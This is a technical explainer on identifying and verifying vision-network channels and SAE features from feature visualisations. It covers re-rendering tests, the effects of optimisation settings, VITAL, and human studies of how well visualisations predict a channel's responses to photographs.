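A separate app on Hugging Face, *Interactive SAE Feature Explorer*, also lets users click patches of any image to find active features. It places the features on a map and shows the top images for each, with heatmaps, and images from the 75th percentile. These weaker examples are useful because a feature's top few images can look much more consistent than the rest. An earlier web app by hugofry, in *Towards Multimodal Interpretability*, lets users browse features of a CLIP vision transformer.

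A lookup can still return features that are wrong for the purpose. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that responds to the Brazilian flag, views of Rio de Janeiro and the pavement pattern at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. They then searched for a similar feature in DINOv2, a model trained without captions. One feature responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most strongly were of lamps.

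The highlighted patch may not be what activates the feature, because attention in a vision transformer mixes information from the whole picture into every patch. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced activations back to the patches that caused them, which often differed from the patches where the feature was active. One feature that seemed to detect an open mouth also needed eyes and a nose. A user who clicked on the mouth looking for a mouth texture would instead get a feature for a roaring face.

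Searching with words requires names for the features, which usually come from having a model describe the images that activate each feature most. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) instead gives the vision encoder a blank white image, turns up one feature and has a language model describe the result. The description then depends on what the feature does, not on accidental similarities between photographs. In *NeuronEye*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) discard rarely active features, name the rest and sort them into 64 groups. They built this to help a model answer questions about pictures, so a text query selects relevant groups, and someone who wants a single feature would still have to look through them.

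Most of these tools show photographs, so an artist has to render the chosen feature to see its look. The artist can use the atlas objective with $\mathbf{d}_j$ in place of $\mathbf{v}$, or maximise the strength $z_j$ directly. The two methods can give different pictures because $z_j$ depends on the encoder's weights, while $\mathbf{d}_j$ comes from the decoder.

A feature has no channel number in the original network. Stevens and colleagues use identifiers such as CLIP-24K/20652, which give the model, the approximate number of features and the index. To find the same feature, someone else also needs the layer and the autoencoder's weights, because another training run can put a different feature at index 20652. To share an atlas cell or any other mixture without an index, one has to save the vector itself, along with its model and layer.

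## Checking that a candidate neuron is the right one

A search usually ends with a shortlist of channels, and someone who picks one may be claiming either of two things. The first is that the channel produces the picture, meaning that feature visualisation gives similar pictures when run on it with the right settings. The second is that the channel detects what the picture shows, for example that a channel with a wheel-like rendering responds to wheels in photographs. Rendering the channel again can settle the first claim for practical purposes, but it can't settle the second, however good the match.

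### Rendering the candidate again

A fair test uses the settings that produced the original picture, including the objective, image size, number of steps and random transformations. It also needs several random starts, because a single new rendering doesn't show how much the channel's pictures vary.

Suppose the searcher makes $n$ new renderings and adds the query, giving $n+1$ pictures. A similarity score $s$, based on a Gram matrix or an embedding, then compares every pair. The average similarity of picture $i$ to the others is

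$$a_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\neq i} s(P_i,P_j)$$

If the query came from the same channel and settings, it is one more random rendering, and the chance that it has the lowest average is $1/(n+1)$, or 5 percent with 19 new renderings. At the 17.3 seconds per picture that Reinbold and Westermann measured, making those 19 takes about five and a half minutes. The searcher should save them in the same size and file format as the query, so that compression doesn't make the query look different from the rest.

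The invented results below are for three candidates, with 19 renderings each.

| | Channel A | Channel B | Channel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of the new renderings | 0.78 to 0.88 | 0.75 to 0.86 | 0.74 to 0.85 |
| Average of the query | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.80 |

The query picture doesn't fit among candidate B's renderings, so B is wrong unless the renderings used different settings from the original picture. Candidates A and C both pass. The searcher can also use Reinbold and Westermann's re-optimisation test if they know the exact objective and the picture has hardly changed since the optimisation ended.

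### Comparing the runners-up

Before choosing between A and C, the searcher has to know whether the score can distinguish them. One way to test this is to treat each of the 38 renderings in turn as a query of unknown origin and assign it to the channel whose other renderings it resembles more. If 35 of the 38 go to the right channel, the score separates A from C well, and the searcher can use it on the real query. If only 20 do, the score is hardly better than chance, and the searcher should report both channels.

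This comparison should include every plausible channel near the top of the original ranking. Rendering each of ten channels 19 times would take about 55 minutes, but rendering each five times takes 14 minutes and is enough to discard the obvious mismatches.

The searcher should also compare the pictures by eye, since a score can miss details such as which way whiskers point. But someone who already has a favourite channel will tend to see a match. To avoid this bias, a helper can pick the closest match from five unlabelled renderings, one from each of five channels, then repeat the choice with fresh renderings. A helper who guesses has a 1 in 125 chance of picking the favourite three times in a row.

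Dataset examples can expose a wrong identifier. If a catalogue shows cars for channel 447 but the searcher's copy of the network returns dogs for the same number, the two are probably different channels, perhaps because the weights differ or the layer names have shifted by one. Dataset examples are weaker evidence about which channel made a rendering, because related channels can share many top photographs.

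### Why one channel can look different

A failed match counts against a candidate only if the settings are right, and the searcher often has to guess them. Changing the starting noise mostly moves the motifs around, but other settings can alter what the picture appears to show.

Some programs make several pictures of a channel at once and push them apart with a diversity term. In *Feature Visualization*, this term compares the Gram matrices $G_a$ and $G_b$ of every pair of pictures:

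$$C_{\text{diversity}} = -\sum_a\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\cdot\mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\rVert\,\lVert\mathrm{vec}(G_b)\rVert}$$

Here $\mathrm{vec}$ turns a matrix into one long list. The optimisation maximises this term along with the usual objective. The plain rendering of channel 143 in `mixed4a` has eyes and only downward curves, which suggests the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some pictures have no eyes and one has upward curves, so fur texture is a better description. The dataset examples broadly support this, and include a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur. However, the diversity term can also add unrelated details, including eyes, so a picture made with it may contain something that a plain rendering of the right channel lacks.

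The parametrisation, or the way the program stores the image during optimisation, matters too. Suppose the program stores coefficients $\mathbf{c}$ and computes the pixels as $\mathbf{x} = A\mathbf{c}$. If $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient for the pixels, the chain rule gives $A^T\mathbf{g}$ for the coefficients, so a small step changes the picture by

$$\Delta\mathbf{x} = \epsilon\, A A^T \mathbf{g}$$

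instead of $\epsilon\,\mathbf{g}$. If $A$ scales each Fourier component by one over its frequency, a component with 16 times the frequency takes steps 256 times smaller. Adam evens out the steps of the coefficients, which reduces the factor to about 16. Fine noise therefore builds up more slowly than broad shapes. The possible optima stay the same, but the optimisation may end at a different one. A newer method called MACO goes further by fixing the strength of every frequency at that of a typical image and optimising only the phases, which determine where the patterns lie.

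Regularisation can weaken real edges along with the noise, so a channel that detects thin lines may produce a soft, blurry picture. For an output neuron, the objective can be the score for its class or the probability computed from all the classes' scores. The probability also rises when the scores of other classes fall, so a picture optimised for it may show little of the class itself. *Feature Visualization* reports that optimising the score gives better pictures.

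A generator can change the picture even more. One version of InceptionV1, trained on the celebrity photographs in the CelebA dataset, has pairs of renderings in which both pictures maximise the mean activation of the same channel. One picture is made by changing pixels directly, and the other by searching the outputs of StyleGAN2, an image generator, so it can only be something that StyleGAN2 can produce. A searcher whose query picture came from a generator should render several unrelated channels through the same generator. Whatever appears in all of those pictures probably comes from the generator, and only the differences help to identify the channel.

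### VITAL and its reference photographs

With VITAL, Görgün and colleagues optimise a new picture until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of real reference images, instead of maximising the neuron's activation. For an output neuron, the references are 50 random photographs of its class. For a neuron inside the network, they are the 50 small crops that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

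To compare two distributions, the program sorts the activations in each channel. Suppose a channel has the values (5, 1, 3) at three positions of the new picture, and the sorted reference values are 0, 2 and 9. The program gives the highest reference value to the position with the highest activation, and so on down, which makes the target (9, 0, 2). The mean squared difference is

$$\frac{(5-9)^2+(1-0)^2+(3-2)^2}{3} = 6$$

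The optimisation then changes the picture to reduce this difference. This makes repeated motifs less likely, because a channel that is highly active everywhere doesn't match a photograph in which the motif occurs once. For neurons inside the network, the program also multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributes to the chosen neuron. This keeps grass out of the picture when the neuron detects an animal's face and grass just happens to appear in the same photographs.

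Görgün and colleagues tested the pictures on 58 people in three ways:

- Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well pictures of ten classes fitted the class names.
- They rated how closely pictures of inner neurons resembled the image crops that excite those neurons most. Here the only rival was MACO.
- They described pictures in their own words, and a text encoder compared each description with the hidden class name.

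In both rating tasks, VITAL received about ten times as many scores of 4 or 5 as the other methods. When people described the pictures freely, the median similarity between their descriptions and the right name was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods. At the fifth percentile, the similarity was nearly 0.5 for VITAL and 0.25 for the others.

The free descriptions are the most convincing result, because participants had no answer in front of them. The second rating task favours VITAL, because participants judged its pictures against the same kind of crops that VITAL builds them from. A picture could score well by copying the crops, including details that the neuron ignores, although the relevance scores should remove some of those details.

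The supplement to *VITAL* reports a measurement that doesn't depend on human taste. It compares how strongly 90 inner neurons of a ResNet50 respond to optimised renderings and to their top 50 ImageNet photographs. The AUC is the share of rendering and photograph pairs in which the rendering gets the higher response. VITAL scored 0.56, the standard Fourier method 0.31 and MACO 0.26. So the renderings from MACO and the Fourier method, which both try to maximise the activation, usually activated a neuron less than its top photographs did. This is a reason to compare a new rendering's activation with that of the top photographs. If the rendering's activation is far lower, the optimisation may have failed, and a poor match is then little evidence against the channel.

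The reference photographs are also a setting that affects the picture. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from outside the class to the references, a separate CLIP model recognised the class in 47 percent of the pictures, down from 67 percent. The network under study still recognised it in 99.9 percent. Checking a VITAL picture therefore requires the original references or a similar set. The picture may not resemble the Lucid picture of the same channel.

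### How well people predict a channel from its picture

Everything so far concerns which channel produced a picture. Several experiments bear on the second claim by measuring whether people who see a channel's visualisations can predict how it responds to photographs.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants two photographs and asked them to pick the one that strongly excited an InceptionV1 channel. The other hardly excited it, and guessing would be right half the time. Participants could also see reference images that excited the channel most and least. With nine optimised images of each kind as references, they were right 82 percent of the time. With photographs instead, they were right 92 percent of the time, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster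 on average.

Most catalogues show one optimised picture per neuron. People who saw a single optimised picture were only 65 percent accurate, against 73 percent with a single photograph. Experts did no better than lay people, so a helper for the blind comparison doesn't need to know about networks. Channels that researchers had chosen for their clear pictures were not significantly easier than random ones.

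Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) set a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They took a photograph that strongly excited a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the channel more. This requires knowing which part of the photograph excites the channel, which optimised pictures are supposed to be especially good at showing.

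Online participants were right 60 percent of the time with no reference images, 68 percent with optimised pictures, and 66 to 67 percent with photographs or other kinds of reference. Simply choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible gave the right answer 63 percent of the time, without any reference. The two researchers who designed the test did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

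If people either know the answer or guess, an accuracy of $a$ means that they know it in a share $2a-1$ of the trials. This simple model makes the results easier to compare:

| Task | Help given | Accuracy | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which photograph excites the channel? | Nine optimised pictures of each kind | 82% | 64% |
| | Nine photographs of each kind | 92% | 84% |
| | One optimised picture | 65% | 30% |
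| | One photograph | 73% | 46% |
| Which patch does less damage? | None | 60% | 20% |
| | Optimised pictures | 68% | 36% |

These two experiments used InceptionV1, for which researchers have tuned feature visualisation more than for any other network. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the choice between two photographs with 767 units from nine networks. They collected over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed their quality checks. Participants were right about 80 percent of the time with example photographs, and did worse with optimised pictures for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet.

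The photographs in that test came from the two extremes of each unit's activation. For two of the networks, the researchers also tried slightly less extreme photographs, taking the strongly activating ones from around the 99th percentile. Accuracy then fell almost to chance when optimised pictures were the reference. A visualisation may therefore give a fair idea of the few photographs that activate a channel most, but almost no idea of how it responds to the rest.

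In 2025 Görgün and colleagues ran a second study with 42 people, following the 2021 protocol. For nine inner neurons of a ResNet50, participants answered correctly 95.2 percent of the time with VITAL, 88.9 percent with MACO and 87.3 percent with the Fourier method. These percentages are consistent with 126 answers per method, so VITAL's lead over MACO would be eight answers. The scores are much higher than those from 2021, but nine neurons are too few to show that visualisations have become that much more informative. The supplement also gives no result for plain photographs, which had been the strongest competitor in the task of choosing between two photographs.

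### How a network processes visualisations and photographs

People might do poorly because optimised pictures are hard to read. Geirhos and colleagues looked for a problem in the pictures themselves. They made visualisations for the output neurons of InceptionV1, where each neuron's class is known, and compared the activations these pictures caused in every layer with those caused by photographs. If $\rho_{\text{vis}}$ is the correlation between a visualisation and photographs of the same class, their score amounts to

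$$\frac{\rho_{\text{vis}}-\rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}}-\rho_{\text{diff}}}$$

where $\rho_{\text{same}}$ is the correlation between two photographs of one class and $\rho_{\text{diff}}$ that between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means that a cat visualisation activates a layer as another cat photograph would. A score of 0 means that it has no more in common with cat photographs than an aeroplane has.

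The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a visualisation can have different colours and edges from a photograph. But the low scores extend into layers that detect parts of objects, where a good visualisation of a cat should activate the same detectors as a photograph of one. The network therefore seems to process the two largely differently before classifying both as "cat". Geirhos and colleagues tested only output neurons this way, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to channels in the middle of the network.

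None of this weakens a match made by re-rendering, because a picture can be exactly what feature visualisation produces for a channel even if it excites that channel by an unusual route.

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what anyone could prove about a unit from its visualisation alone. They treat the unit as a function $f$ that gives every image $x$ an activation between 0 and 1. Perfect feature visualisation would provide the images with the highest and lowest activation, along with those two values, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. Someone who always predicts the midpoint can't be wrong by more than

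$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

They prove that for neural networks in general, no method of reading the visualisations can guarantee a smaller error, or even a correct answer to whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

A single-pixel example shows why. Suppose two units both have an activation of 0, their lowest, when the pixel is black and 1, their highest, when it is white. The first unit's activation jumps to 0.99 at a dark grey and then rises slowly to 1. The second unit's activation stays below 0.01 until a very light grey and then jumps. Their visualisations are identical, but at mid-grey the first unit is almost fully active and the second is almost inactive. Any single prediction for mid-grey is therefore wrong by at least 0.49 for one of them.

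Extra knowledge about the unit can help. If the activation can't change by more than $L$ per unit of distance between images, then

$$f(x) \geq f_{\max} - L\,\lVert x - x_{\max}\rVert$$

so images close enough to the visualisation $x_{\max}$ must also excite the unit. But this says little about photographs, which are usually far from any visualisation, unless $L$ is very small.

The proof concerns only what can be guaranteed in the worst case. Visualisations of real channels are often more reliable than that, since the participants who saw nine optimised pictures were right 82 percent of the time. The proof also assumes that the visualisations are the only evidence, but a searcher who has the network can run more images through it. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore, not to confirm, and always combining them with other evidence such as dataset examples. They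 also show that someone can alter a network so that its visualisations mislead while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes, so visualisations alone are not enough to check a model from an untrusted source.

### Testing what the channel detects

To test the second claim, the searcher should write down what the channel is supposed to detect before looking at more responses. For "wheels", the searcher could collect 50 photographs with wheels and 50 similar ones without, such as photographs of boats and sledges. The AUC is the share of the 2,500 pairs in which the wheel photograph excites the channel more. A value near 0.5 rules out wheels as a useful description, at least for photographs like these. A value of 0.95 supports it, but the channel may still be responding to roads or tyres.

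Covering parts of the photographs can distinguish between these possibilities. The participants in the 2021 experiment had to predict the effect of a patch, but a searcher can measure it in a fraction of a second. If covering the wheels removes most of the activation and covering an equal area of road doesn't, the wheels matter. Patches introduce edges, so trying more than one colour is worthwhile.

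Photographs from several levels of activation, such as the top 0.1, 1 and 5 percent, may include round clocks or plates of food as well as wheels. "Round things with spokes" might then be a better description than "wheels". The channel is still the one that produces the picture, and its identifier stays the same.
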